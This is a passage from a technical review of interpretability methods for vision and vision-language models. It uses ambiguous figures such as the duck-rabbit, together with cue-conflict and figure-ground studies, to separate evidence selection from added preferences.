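| Head that attends to the image | (0.6, 0.2) | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
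| MLP | (0.4, 0) | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Head that attends to the hint | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.4 | 2.0 | +1.6 |
| Sum | (1.2, 1.1) | 2.4 | 3.4 | +1.0 |

The model gives "rabbit" a probability of 73%. Without the last head, the logit difference would be −0.6 and the probability 35%, so that head changes the answer. It seems to raise the rabbit's logit rather than lower the duck's, but this claim needs a baseline, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, subtract the average logit over all classes from the logit they want to explain.

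Because the head attends to text, its contribution of 1.6 looks like the constant b in the definition of addition. However, in LLaVA the question comes after the image tokens, so earlier layers may already have moved rabbit evidence from the image into the tokens of the hint. Direct attribution covers only the last step of this process. Repeating the calculation on a plain picture of a duck can distinguish addition, where the contribution stays at 1.6, from selection, where it falls to about zero.

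With the logit lens, a researcher takes the vector from an intermediate layer, treats it as the final one and computes the logits. If the three components write in the order of the table, the logit difference is −0.2 after the first, −0.6 after the second and 1.0 at the end. These are running totals of the contributions that attribution measures individually. Researchers mainly use the lens to find the layer at which the rabbit overtakes the duck. If the model works by selection, both animals should score well above unrelated words before one pulls ahead, but a constant added in a late layer can produce the same curve. The lens is least reliable in early layers, which may represent a rabbit along a direction that only later layers turn towards w_rabbit. "Rabbit" then gets a low score even though a probe on the same layer can detect the rabbit.

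### Sparse autoencoders

A probe requires the researcher to decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from the activations alone, and the researcher works out afterwards what each one represents. In the TopK version, which Kim and colleagues use, the two steps are

a = TopK(W_enc(h − m))

ĥ = W_dec a + m

Here m is a learned offset. The encoder matrix W_enc computes one number per feature, TopK keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero, and the columns of W_dec are the feature directions vⱼ. Training reduces the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), the dictionaries for most models had 7,680 features, of which at most 38 could be active on a patch.

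If a feature active on plain rabbits and another active on plain ducks are both active on the duck-rabbit, that is evidence of co-activation, the first premise in the argument for selection. But whether a TopK feature counts as active depends on how strong the other features are. A weak rabbit feature drops out if 38 features for lines and curves are stronger, even though the picture contains some evidence for a rabbit, while even a patch of blank paper has a top 38. Comparing a feature's strength on the duck-rabbit with its strength on plain pictures avoids part of this problem. Nearly all coefficients are exactly zero, so any statistic that ranks images by them must also handle ties correctly.

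The location of an active feature can also mislead, because attention mixes information between patches and a feature on one patch may respond to something elsewhere in the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) tested this in a CLIP encoder by inserting selected patches into an image and measuring how much of a feature's activation they restored. Patches chosen by tracing the feature back to its inputs restored considerably more than patches chosen by where the feature was strongest. A "rabbit" feature that is strongest on the long shapes of the duck-rabbit may therefore depend partly on the mouth on the other side of the head.

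### Ablation and activation patching

To ablate an SAE feature, a researcher subtracts its contribution from the activation, so that h becomes h − aⱼvⱼ, and runs the remaining layers. Stevens and colleagues get the same result by encoding the activation, recording the reconstruction error h − ĥ, changing the feature's coefficient, decoding, adding the error back and comparing the outputs. If they left out the error, they would mistake the effects of the SAE's imperfect reconstruction for effects of the edit.

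In one example, CLIP classified a photograph as a blue jay. Turning down a feature for blue feathers changed the answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In another, a linear classifier labeled every patch of a scene using the output of DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without text. Turning down a feature for sand changed the labels of the sandy patches to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the rest of the scene mostly unchanged. These examples show that editing a feature can have the effect expected from its label, but they were chosen as illustrations and don't show how often this happens.

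Ablation directly tests for selection because it removes evidence without changing the picture. In the earlier worked example, the duck-rabbit had rabbit evidence of 0.8, and a hint raised the rabbit's logit to 2.4 either by tripling the weight (selection) or by adding 1.6 (addition). If a researcher removes all the rabbit evidence and gives the hint again, the logit is 0 under selection and 1.6 under addition. Removing all of it is difficult, however, and if any remains, the hint will still have some effect under selection too. The replacement value also matters because zero may be unusual for a feature that is nearly always active. Kim and colleagues use the feature's median over the dataset instead.

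In activation patching, the researcher runs the model twice, for instance once with the hint and once without, and copies an activation from the first run into the second. If copying one head's output changes the answer from duck to rabbit, that output is sufficient to carry the effect of the hint. This doesn't show whether the effect is selection or addition, because the copied vector may contain reweighted image evidence, a constant or both. To narrow it down, the researcher can copy only the attention weights, leaving the content of the tokens as it was in the second run. If the weights alone reproduce the change, the hint changed how the model uses evidence already present. The researcher can also copy the same head's output between two runs on a plain duck, where addition predicts the same shift.

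Testing every feature this way takes many runs, so researchers often use an approximation called attribution patching. For an activation u, a replacement u′ and an output score m, the estimated effect is

I = (∂m/∂u) · (u − u′)

The gradient gives the slope at one point, so the estimate can be wrong for large changes. Vision transformers also have noisy gradients. Kim and colleagues used such estimates to pick small sets of features, called circuits, and measured how much of a class score each circuit could reproduce on its own. For CLIP, circuits reproduced 52% of the score with ordinary gradients and 82% with gradients corrected for noise.

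### Steering

In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation, h′ = h + λv, and observes the output. If adding the rabbit direction to the activation for a plain duck image makes the model answer "rabbit", the later layers can use that direction, though they may not normally do so. A large λ may also produce activations unlike any that occurred in training. Because the researcher supplied the rabbit evidence, a successful edit by itself doesn't show what a hint does.

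Combining steering with a hint is more informative. Suppose a researcher adds 0.5 units of rabbit evidence to a plain duck image. Without a hint, the rabbit's logit rises by 0.5. If the hint triples the weight, the same edit raises the logit by 1.5. If the hint adds a constant, the edit still raises it by 0.5, on top of the hint's own 1.6. The researcher can therefore measure the weight g as the slope of the logit against the added evidence, without finding a natural picture with exactly the right amount of evidence.

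### Why a failed intervention is weak evidence

A model that still answers "rabbit" after a researcher ablates a rabbit feature may still depend on rabbit evidence in the picture. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, found an example in a classifier of aircraft types. Sharma chose eight SAE features that mostly responded to recognisable parts, such as landing gear or cabin windows, and tested each on the 50 patches where it was strongest. Blurring the area around the patch changed the predicted class in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random area of the same image. Setting the feature to zero across the whole image never changed the class.

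The logits explain part of the gap. Blurring lowered the correct class's logit by 4.5 on average, while removing the feature lowered it by 0.1. The blur damaged everything in up to nine of the 49 positions in the classifier's grid, whereas the ablation removed one feature out of 8,192. If ten features each contribute 0.08 to the rabbit's logit, removing one lowers the logit by only 0.08, which will rarely change an answer. Sharma's study is small and the features were hand-picked, but this difficulty affects any classifier that spreads its evidence across many features. Ablating groups of related features and measuring logits instead of changed answers would make the test more sensitive.

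An intervention may also fail because of the tool. If the SAE captured only part of the rabbit evidence, the rest is in the reconstruction error, and adding that error back, as Stevens and colleagues do, restores evidence the researcher meant to remove. A sign error can also make an intervention fail. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model in which an SAE direction pointed almost opposite to the true feature. Steering "up" along it pushed the output below zero, the network replaced the negative values with zero, and the measured effect was exactly 0.0. The researchers then changed their code to account for the sign of each match.

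A hint may still work after a researcher ablates the rabbit features, either because it adds a constant or because it selects among rabbit features the researcher missed. Ablating the same features on an unambiguous image of a rabbit helps distinguish these explanations. If the model still recognises the rabbit, the ablation was too weak to test for selection.

### How reliable SAE features are in vision models

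People can interpret many SAE features, and find them easier to interpret than individual neurons. Kim and colleagues mixed pictures representing features with pictures representing neurons, and raters judged them without knowing which was which. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field gave features higher scores in every layer. The middle layers, which had features for things such as the gap between two objects, were the hardest to interpret.

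Colin and colleagues ran a stricter test, with 377 participants and features from six vision transformers. People saw examples of a feature and then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image, where chance would score 50. The median score was 86 for a supervised classifier and 80 for a CLIP encoder of the same size. It was 71 for DINOv2, although people were most confident when describing that model's features. Confidence in a label such as "rabbit ears" is therefore poor evidence that the label is right. The researchers also found a flaw in an earlier kind of test, in which people chose which of two images activated a unit. When the most informative examples were replaced with nearly useless ones, participants still chose correctly 60% of the time for one network, so guessing by elimination had inflated the scores.

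A feature's label also has to remain accurate when the picture changes. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute and checked whether the matching feature changed. For SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2, a larger dictionary could make the match worse, so training a larger SAE does not reliably produce a cleaner rabbit feature.

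Groups of features clearly affect the class score. The circuits that Kim and colleagues found reproduced 82 to 94% of it in three encoders, compared with 27 to 30% for random sets of features. Single features often have small effects, as in Sharma's study, and these effects may depend on the training run that produced the SAE. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points and matched their features by direction. Li then ablated each feature and its match separately, and counted the pair as a success if the two effects differed by no more than half the size of the first feature's effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary size. The lowest figure came from a middle layer of DINOv2 and the highest from a late layer with a smaller dictionary.

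No pair passed when Li used an SAE with random directions or shuffled the matches. Those controls are a weak test, because two unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are rarely close to each other. The failure rate among properly matched features is more important, and it was at least 30% in every setting. Li also tried to name features after the objects in the images, but for more than nine in ten features, no object category accounted for half of the activity. The annotations covered only whole objects, so some of the unnamed features may represent parts or textures. Even so, features that represent only one kind of object, such as rabbits, are probably not typical.

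Studies of language models give further reason for caution. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs in which some parts kept their random starting values or stayed close to them. These scored about as well as normal SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). In synthetic data where the true features were known, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of them while explaining 71% of the variance. An SAE that produces convincing labels and successful edits may therefore still have missed most of a network's features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) concluded that two standard quality measures should not be used and that others are noisier than researchers had assumed. It is less clear whether vision SAEs do equally badly against random baselines.

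Bistable pictures pose another problem, because most are drawings and researchers usually train vision SAEs on photographs. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) trained linear classifiers on SAE features of ImageNet photographs, then tested them on other kinds of image. On pencil sketches, the SAE features gave about the same accuracy as the original activations (63% against 62% for DINOv2, and 54% for both with CLIP). On paintings, cartoons and other art, they gave lower accuracy (66% against 75% for DINOv2, and 56% against 58% for CLIP). Sketches thus seem less of a problem than other art. But each classifier combined all the features, so its accuracy could stay high even if individual features changed their meaning.

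The evidence about single features is only anecdotal. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature for accidents that responded to both photographs of crashed cars and cartoon crashes, whereas the closest DINOv2 feature responded unreliably. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that steering with an SAE could improve classification on familiar images but harm it on unfamiliar ones, and that a high reconstruction error was a warning sign. Researchers who study the duck-rabbit can measure this error on the drawing before they interpret any feature.

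### Controls

A good test needs unambiguous pictures of each reading, drawn in the same style as the ambiguous one. Researchers can use them to label the features, and can use the plain duck to see what a hint does when there is no evidence for a rabbit. If the unambiguous pictures are photographs and the ambiguous picture is a drawing, researchers may mistake differences in style for differences in evidence. The image pairs from Klotz and colleagues are a useful example because only one attribute changes. Choosing features on some pictures and testing them on others is also safer, since the best of several thousand features will look good by chance on the pictures used to choose it.

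To interpret co-activation, researchers can compare the duck-rabbit with a picture of a duck beside a rabbit, which should activate both duck and rabbit features although nothing in it is ambiguous. If the duck-rabbit produces the same pattern, the encoder may treat it as a scene with two animals. Location can distinguish the cases because both sets of features should depend on the same parts of the duck-rabbit drawing, but on different parts of a scene with two animals. This comparison requires patch tokens because the CLS token combines the whole image.

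Interventions need to be compared with edits to random features that change the activation by the same amount. A feature picked at random from a large dictionary is probably inactive on the picture, so simply ablating it would remove nothing and make any other edit look specific. Measures of whole circuits also need random baselines. When Kim and colleagues removed their CLIP circuits, the class score fell by 99.7%, but removing random sets of features also lowered it by 84.4%.

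Finally, the model must not be able to answer from memory. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested vision-language models on images altered to contradict expectations, and many of the wrong answers matched those expectations. A memorised description of the duck-rabbit would look like addition in every test above. New drawings, such as Takatsuki and colleagues' visual anagrams, reduce this risk.

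### What each method should show

The predictions below assume a hint that favours the rabbit. A "plain duck" is a picture of a duck with no evidence for a rabbit, and "interference" means the duck's features overlap positively with the readout for "rabbit".

| Method | Selection | Addition | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the encoder's output | Evidence for both animals in the duck-rabbit, none for a rabbit in the plain duck | The hint can lead to "rabbit" even where the probe detects no rabbit | Apparent rabbit evidence in the plain duck, stronger when the duck is clearer |
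| Logit lens | The hint raises "rabbit" in the duck-rabbit but not in the plain duck | The hint raises "rabbit" by the same amount in both | "Rabbit" rises with duck evidence, even without a hint |
| Direct logit attribution | The hint-dependent contribution grows with rabbit evidence | The hint-dependent contribution is constant across pictures | Duck features contribute positively to the rabbit's logit |
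| Sparse autoencoder on the encoder's output | Features of both animals are active in the duck-rabbit | Rabbit features may be inactive although the answer is "rabbit" | Rabbit features may be inactive, but active duck directions align with the rabbit readout |
| Ablation | Removing all rabbit features removes the hint's effect | The hint keeps its full effect | Removing duck features lowers the rabbit's logit |
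| Activation patching from a run with the hint to one without | The rabbit's logit shifts in the duck-rabbit but not in the plain duck | It shifts by the same amount in both | No hint needed: copying in stronger duck features raises it |
| Steering towards "rabbit" | The hint makes each unit of steering more effective | The hint's effect and the steering effect simply add up | Steering towards "duck" also raises the rabbit's logit |

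## Conflicting shapes and cues in models without language

An image classifier or a standalone vision encoder receives no prompt, so anything it adds to a picture must come from its weights. What it adds is easiest to recognise where part of the picture is missing. BEiT is a vision transformer that learned by filling in such gaps. A learned placeholder vector replaces each hidden patch, and the model predicts which entry from a fixed "visual codebook" belongs there. Each entry represents a small piece of image. Because the model chooses from a fixed set of entries, filling a gap is a classification task with one logit per entry.

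### A dart or a triangle

Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, used this task to create a conflict between two shapes. A dart is a four-sided shape like an arrowhead, with a notch on one side. Its convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains it, is a triangle. If S is the dart and H(S) its hull, the notch is the part of the triangle outside the dart:

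M = H(S) \ S

The test used 10,000 black darts on a white background, with random positions, orientations, sizes and angles, and hid the patches covering the notch. BEiT reliably favoured filling the gap with black, which completes the triangle (the convex reading), over filling it with white, which preserves the dart (the concave reading).

If the mask covers every patch that the notch touches, the visible image is identical to that of a solid triangle with the same patches hidden. BEiT then cannot tell which shape was there, so its preference must come from a learned expectation. This is addition, but what is added depends on the picture, because the visible edges trigger the expectation, much as a dog's head can trigger the answer "four legs". Arnold and Gröbner describe the conflict as one between local evidence for the notch and a global expectation of convexity. That description fits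 only if some of the notch's edge remains visible in a neighbouring patch.

To find where the preference arises, they applied direct logit attribution with codebook entries in place of words. For a component with output o and a codebook matrix W, the score is

score = (o · W)[black entries] − (o · W)[white entries]

A positive score favours the triangle and a negative one favours the dart. The median score of the residual stream stayed near zero until the last layer, where it became clearly positive. Scores also varied much more between darts in that layer, partly because of a few outliers, so the preference for the triangle may depend on details such as how sharp the angles are.

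The attention and MLP outputs had no significant direct effect at any depth. Arnold and Gröbner conclude that many small contributions accumulate gradually until they push the model past a threshold. But the residual stream is the running total of those contributions, so its score should also rise gradually. The two results may be compatible, because medians over thousands of shapes don't have to add up as the scores for a single shape do, and layer normalisation complicates the comparison, but how the preference builds up remains unclear.

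Attention head 9 in layer 0, the first layer (L0H9), consistently favoured the triangle by a small amount, while head 6 in layer 9 (L9H6) favoured the dart. The researchers suggest that L0H9 "seeds" a weak bias that later layers turn into a decision.

They tested this by multiplying the output of L0H9 by a factor α and comparing BEiT's predicted probabilities with those for an ideal triangle and an ideal dart. The predictions were closer to the triangle at the normal value of α = 1 and closer to the dart at α = 0.3, where the reconstructed images now showed the notch. L0H9 therefore affects the completion more than its small direct score suggests, presumably by influencing later layers.

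This doesn't yet show that L0H9 is a "convexity head", because the figure was black and the background white. A head that copies black from neighbouring patches would also get a positive score, and L9H6 might copy white. Reversing the colours would help to separate these explanations. Arnold and Gröbner tried several heads with factors from −2 to 2 but present the result only for L0H9, so it is hard to judge how unusual its effect is. They also acknowledge that they studied one architecture with synthetic shapes. Photographs usually contain shading, texture and familiar objects, which could outweigh a preference for convex outlines.

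### Figure and ground in other models

Other vision transformers also favour convex shapes. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, studied masked autoencoders, which fill in hidden patches by predicting pixel values. They found the main direction along which activations varied and used photographs to check which end corresponded to objects. In pictures where a convex and a concave region competed, the convex one usually fell at the object end. Adding a margin around the picture reversed this in one of three examples, so which region is treated as the object can depend on the whole image. The evidence for this preference for convex shapes comes from only a handful of pictures.

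*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests 25 models, including BEiT. The researchers trained linear probes to classify patches of photographs as figure or ground, then applied them to artificial pictures with random textures and colours. The probes were often nearly perfect at identifying a surrounded shape as the figure. Most also favoured the convex side of a curved boundary, though less strongly, and there was no clear preference for symmetrical regions. Probes on untrained networks did much worse, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the effect.

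Information about figure and ground was usually easiest to read in the middle layers. BEiT's earlier layers may therefore represent a preference that the codebook scores miss, just as the logit lens can miss a rabbit in early layers. The two experiments also used different tasks, since the probes classified visible regions and BEiT had to fill in hidden ones. When a curve is visible in the image, the model can use it as a cue because it has learned in training that the convex side is probably the object.

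### From duck to rabbit in small steps

With a hidden notch, researchers can't vary the strength of the evidence for each reading very finely. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, made pictures that change from a duck to a rabbit in steps. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that takes its instructions from CLIP's text encoder, and mixed the vectors for two prompts:

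v(α) = (1 − α) v("a duck") + α v("a rabbit")

They generated 300 pictures, one for every combination of five values of α from 0.3 to 0.7, ten random starting points, and six settings of the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the generator follows the prompt. Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit". Eight ImageNet classifiers processed the same pictures.

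The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the answers. The boundary is the value of α at which "duck" and "rabbit" are equally likely, and the curve's slope there measures how sharply the answers change. A boundary below 0.5 means a bias towards rabbits. The table shows results for people and three of the classifiers: ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network), ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) and AlexNet (the oldest of the eight).

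| Observer | Boundary, guidance 2.5 | Boundary, guidance 15 | Slope, guidance 2.5 | Slope, guidance 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.49 | 0.49 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 5.1 | 8.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 4.1 | 9.0 |
| AlexNet | 0.36 | 0.46 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

All eight classifiers were biased towards rabbits at every setting, more than people were. Convolutional networks and the vision transformer behaved similarly. Stronger guidance sharpened the change from duck to rabbit for people and most classifiers, with the largest increase between guidance scales of 2.5 and 5. It also tended to move the classifiers' boundaries closer to the middle. AlexNet's boundary moved most, but its slope peaked at a guidance scale of 7.5 and then fell.

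A picture made at α = 0.5 may not show as much duck as rabbit, so comparing people with classifiers, which received the same pictures, is more informative than comparing either with the midpoint. The classifiers could tell the animals apart: seven of them correctly labelled all 120 pictures from unmixed prompts, and AlexNet got 119 right. The bias depends on the pair of animals. With elephants and rabbits, 20 other people were again less biased than the classifiers overall, but the classifiers' biases were smaller than with ducks and rabbits, and AlexNet leaned towards elephants.

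A classifier could favour rabbits because it gives more weight to rabbit features or because it adds a constant to the rabbit classes. If stronger guidance strengthens the evidence for both animals by the same factor, it affects these two biases differently. Unequal weights leave the boundary where it is, while a constant matters less as the evidence grows, so the boundary moves towards the middle.

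The results allow a rough check if we assume a logistic curve, for which the log-odds of "rabbit" at the midpoint are about four times the slope multiplied by the distance from the boundary to 0.5. For ResNet-50 this gives 2.0 at the lowest guidance and 2.2 at the highest, about as stable as a constant preference would produce. For ViT-B/16 the value rises from 1.2 to 2.0, and for AlexNet it falls from 1.8 to 0.6, so a constant preference alone doesn't explain the bias in every classifier. Guidance may also change the pictures in other ways, and most of the reported slopes lie above the upper end of their confidence intervals. The calculation therefore only suggests that an added preference contributes to the bias.

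### Shape against texture

A picture can also contain strong evidence for two classes at once. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures with conflicting cues. In one, a cat has the skin of an elephant. People and networks chose among 16 categories, and the shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that matched either cue:

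shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50. Training the same architecture on images rendered in the styles of random paintings raised its shape bias to 81%. The preference for texture therefore depends on which cues predicted the class during training and is not fixed by the architecture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to this test. The "texture" often included colours, contours and parts of objects. It also covered the background, which gave it a larger area than the shape. Finally, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

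Burgert and colleagues also argued that a network's preference between conflicting cues doesn't measure how much it relies on each cue in ordinary images. They weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs and recorded how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes such as object parts, and a smoothing filter reduced texture while keeping most edges. The table gives accuracy as a share of that on the original photographs.

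| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% |

ResNet-50 with basic training depended most on local shape. Reducing texture affected it slightly more than disrupting global shape did, so these results are consistent with the older claim that texture matters more to such networks than an object's overall outline. But they suggest that part of what looked like texture bias was a reliance on small shapes. Shuffling creates artificial edges between pieces, which could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape, and the filter leaves some texture behind.

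With vision-language models, researchers can ask for one cue without changing the picture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested such models on the cue-conflict pictures in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* With neutral prompts, most had a higher shape bias than CLIP's large encoder (roughly 60%), which many of them use, but none reached the human level. Asking for the shape or the texture moved the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49% and 72%, while the share of answers that matched either cue changed little. Prompts for texture usually had more effect than prompts for shape, perhaps because the models already tended to answer by shape.

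This is good evidence for selection. The researchers used the same prompt for every picture, and a request to identify the texture doesn't name an elephant, a clock or any other object. A constant added to "elephant" would help only when the texture came from an elephant, so to give more texture answers across the whole set, the model has to use the texture in each picture. The effect is limited, as it is in people. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore shape, their shape bias fell only to about 70%. The strongest prompts came from an automated search on the test pictures, so the results show that such prompts exist, but not how well they would work on new images.

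### The same pieces in a different order

Another weakness of shape bias is that it rises when a model gets worse at recognising texture, even if the model gets no better at recognising shape. Doshi, Fel and colleagues, in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, found that removing the conflicting texture from the background raised shape bias across 86 models. The increase was about as large as that from training on stylised images, which supports the objection that the background had favoured texture.

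They then built a test that doesn't reward a model for ignoring texture. An image generator produced pairs of pictures from the same 16 square patches, arranged in one order to show, for example, a wolf and in another to show an elephant. The Configural Shape Score is the fraction of N pairs in which a model f names both animals correctly:

CSS = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(xᵢ′) = yᵢ′ ]

Here xᵢ and xᵢ′ are the two arrangements, yᵢ and yᵢ′ are the animals they show, and the bracket is 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. With nine possible animals, random guessing scores 1/81, or 1.2%. A model that ignores how the patches are arranged must give both pictures the same answer, so it scores zero.

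The 86 models ranged from near chance to close to the human score. ResNet-50 scored 16.7% and the self-supervised encoder DINOv2-B/14 scored 61.1%. A supervised vision transformer scored 23.6% and SigLIP, a CLIP-type model of the same size, scored 77.8%, although their ImageNet accuracy was almost the same (76% and 75%). Part of that gap may come from how the models answered, because SigLIP compared the picture with captions for the nine animals while the supervised model used its ImageNet classes. Training on stylised images greatly raised shape bias but had little effect on the new score, and differences in shape bias accounted for only about 41% of the variation in that score. With only 72 pairs, a single pair changes a score by 1.4 percentage points, but scores on a larger set of 1,440 pairs correlated closely with those on the first set (r = 0.99).

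The models might have relied on the borders between patches, which change with the arrangement. Doshi and colleagues tested this with BagNets, convolutional networks that can only use regions up to 33 pixels across. These scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so local border patterns are not enough for the task.

In vision transformers, a high score seems to depend largely on attention over longer distances. Restricting each patch in a middle layer of DINOv2 to attending within one or two patches of itself lowered the score sharply, while allowing it to attend only to more distant patches made little difference. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another high-scoring model, activations were most similar for pictures with the same pieces. By the last layers, they were most similar for pictures of the same animal. ResNet-50 did not show this shift at any layer.

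The arrangement of patches in these pictures determines the animal, though no single patch does, and that arrangement is part of the image. A model can therefore tell the wolf from the elephant without adding anything to the image, whereas completing BEiT's triangle requires adding something that isn't there.

### What split probabilities show

A classifier that gives "duck" and "rabbit" 50% each may look as if it represents both readings. But the 50% in the experiment by Hu and colleagues doesn't come directly from a classifier's output. They averaged the probabilities of two ImageNet classes for ducks and three for rabbits, then rescaled the results to sum to one:

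p(rabbit) = p̄_rabbit / (p̄_rabbit + p̄_duck)

Rescaling gives 50% for each animal whether the average probabilities are 0.2 each or 0.002 each, though in the second case the classifier has given nearly all its probability to other classes. Hu and colleagues caution that the rescaled values do not measure confidence over all 1,000 classes. The boundary also combines answers to many pictures, so at that value of α a classifier might be undecided about every picture, or certain that half show ducks and half show rabbits.

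Looking at all 1,000 probabilities avoids the first problem, but the most probable classes may not be plausible interpretations of the image. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave 63.9% to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri (a lemur) and 9.6% to black swan. For elephant skin alone, it gave the same three classes 81.4%, 10.3% and 8.2%. The cat's outline changed these proportions, but people see a cat, and every kind of cat was among the 997 other classes that shared about 0.1%.

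A network may still represent a reading that is missing from its answer. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work that found shape features in deep layers of networks whose classifications didn't consistently use them. Gavrikov and colleagues found a similar contrast in vision-language models. The models' answers to cue-conflict pictures were almost always highly confident, and in LLaVA-NeXT 7B the two most probable answers were the shape and the texture for only 17.7% of pictures. Gavrikov and colleagues concluded that the language model effectively disregards the other cue. But a different prompt can change which cue the answer follows, so the encoder's output must have contained usable evidence for both cues for at least some of the pictures that the models answered confidently.

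A network could assign high probabilities to both animals without representing two interpretations of the image, because a single feature that responds to long, parallel shapes could raise both logits.

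## Bistable pictures: what models report and what their encoders hold

A vision-language model can describe one reading of a bistable picture, both or neither, and researchers can look in its encoder for features of any reading it leaves out. A 2024 study by Panagopoulou and colleagues, an early survey of such descriptions, covered 29 pictures and twelve models from six families.

### Reports from 2024

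When forced to choose between two labels, most models clearly preferred one reading of each picture. On average, the models strongly preferred the two faces in the Rubin vase, and moderately preferred the duck in the duck-rabbit and the Necker cube seen from above. The Idefics models and the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 had more balanced preferences.

The models' preferences only partly matched both those of three people who said which reading they saw first and those of 70 people in an older study by Takashima and colleagues. The people in that older study tended to see a vase in two versions of Rubin's picture where the faces formed a continuous background, but the models showed no such preference.

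Panagopoulou and colleagues also altered each picture in 116 ways. Changes in brightness and colour had little effect on most models, with CLIP the main exception. Rotation had a larger effect. At full strength, the colour changes left a monochrome image, presumably a uniform area of colour, yet most models still had similar preferences. If nothing of the picture remained, those preferences must have come from the constant b in the definition of addition. A forced choice therefore partly measures how probable each label is as text. It also measures something about the picture, since rotation affected the results.

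Other results suggest that the language model biases the answers. Replacing the label "beggar" with the rarer "panhandler" for one picture moved the models sharply towards the alternative label, a face. Two kinds of BLIP-2 model with the same image-text training but different language models gave almost opposite answers for some pictures.

The researchers concluded that prompts and synonyms influence the reading more than changes to the image do. This conclusion is less secure, because both kinds of change had small average effects. The prompt mattered most for two CLIP models, which have no language model to write answers. The two learned from different collections, of 400 million and 2 billion images, yet gave identical results. The researchers attribute this to the models' shared architecture, but a processing error seems more likely, because separately trained networks would hardly ever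 produce identical probabilities.

### AmbiBench and unreported readings

*What do VLMs see?* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmbiBench, a much larger collection of 2,238 ambiguous images. According to Agate, Ma and colleagues also amplified a set of attention heads, which they call perceptual-switch heads, in the small vision-language model InternVL3-2B, and accuracy rose from 29% to 42%.

Amplifying a head multiplies whatever it writes to the residual stream. If these heads carry evidence from the image, the intervention performs selection by giving that evidence more weight. If they write much the same vector for every picture, the intervention strengthens an added preference. Either could explain the gain in accuracy. Amplifying the same heads on unambiguous pictures would help distinguish the two explanations, since selection should not make the model report a reading that isn't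 in the picture.

Models also leave out valid answers when a question could refer to several things in an image. *Looking Beyond the One* (2026) found that vision-language models under-reported this ambiguity when they generated text in the usual way, although probes could detect signs of it in their hidden states. Asking for several answers when those signs appeared recovered some of the missing ones without producing too many invented ones. However, two objects that both fit a question are different from two readings of the same lines, and a probe may detect ambiguity even if the hidden states don't encode each reading.

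### Recognising a famous picture

A model's report on a famous picture may also come from memory. Researchers have mostly studied this problem with illusions of size, colour and movement, because these have a correct answer that an experimenter can change.

In 2024, Ullman tested models on "illusion-illusions", pictures that resemble a famous illusion but don't produce it. In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) call this the first systematic test of its kind, but note that it had no human participants and that Ullman alone interpreted the models' open-ended answers. Their own test used fixed answers and included 52 people.

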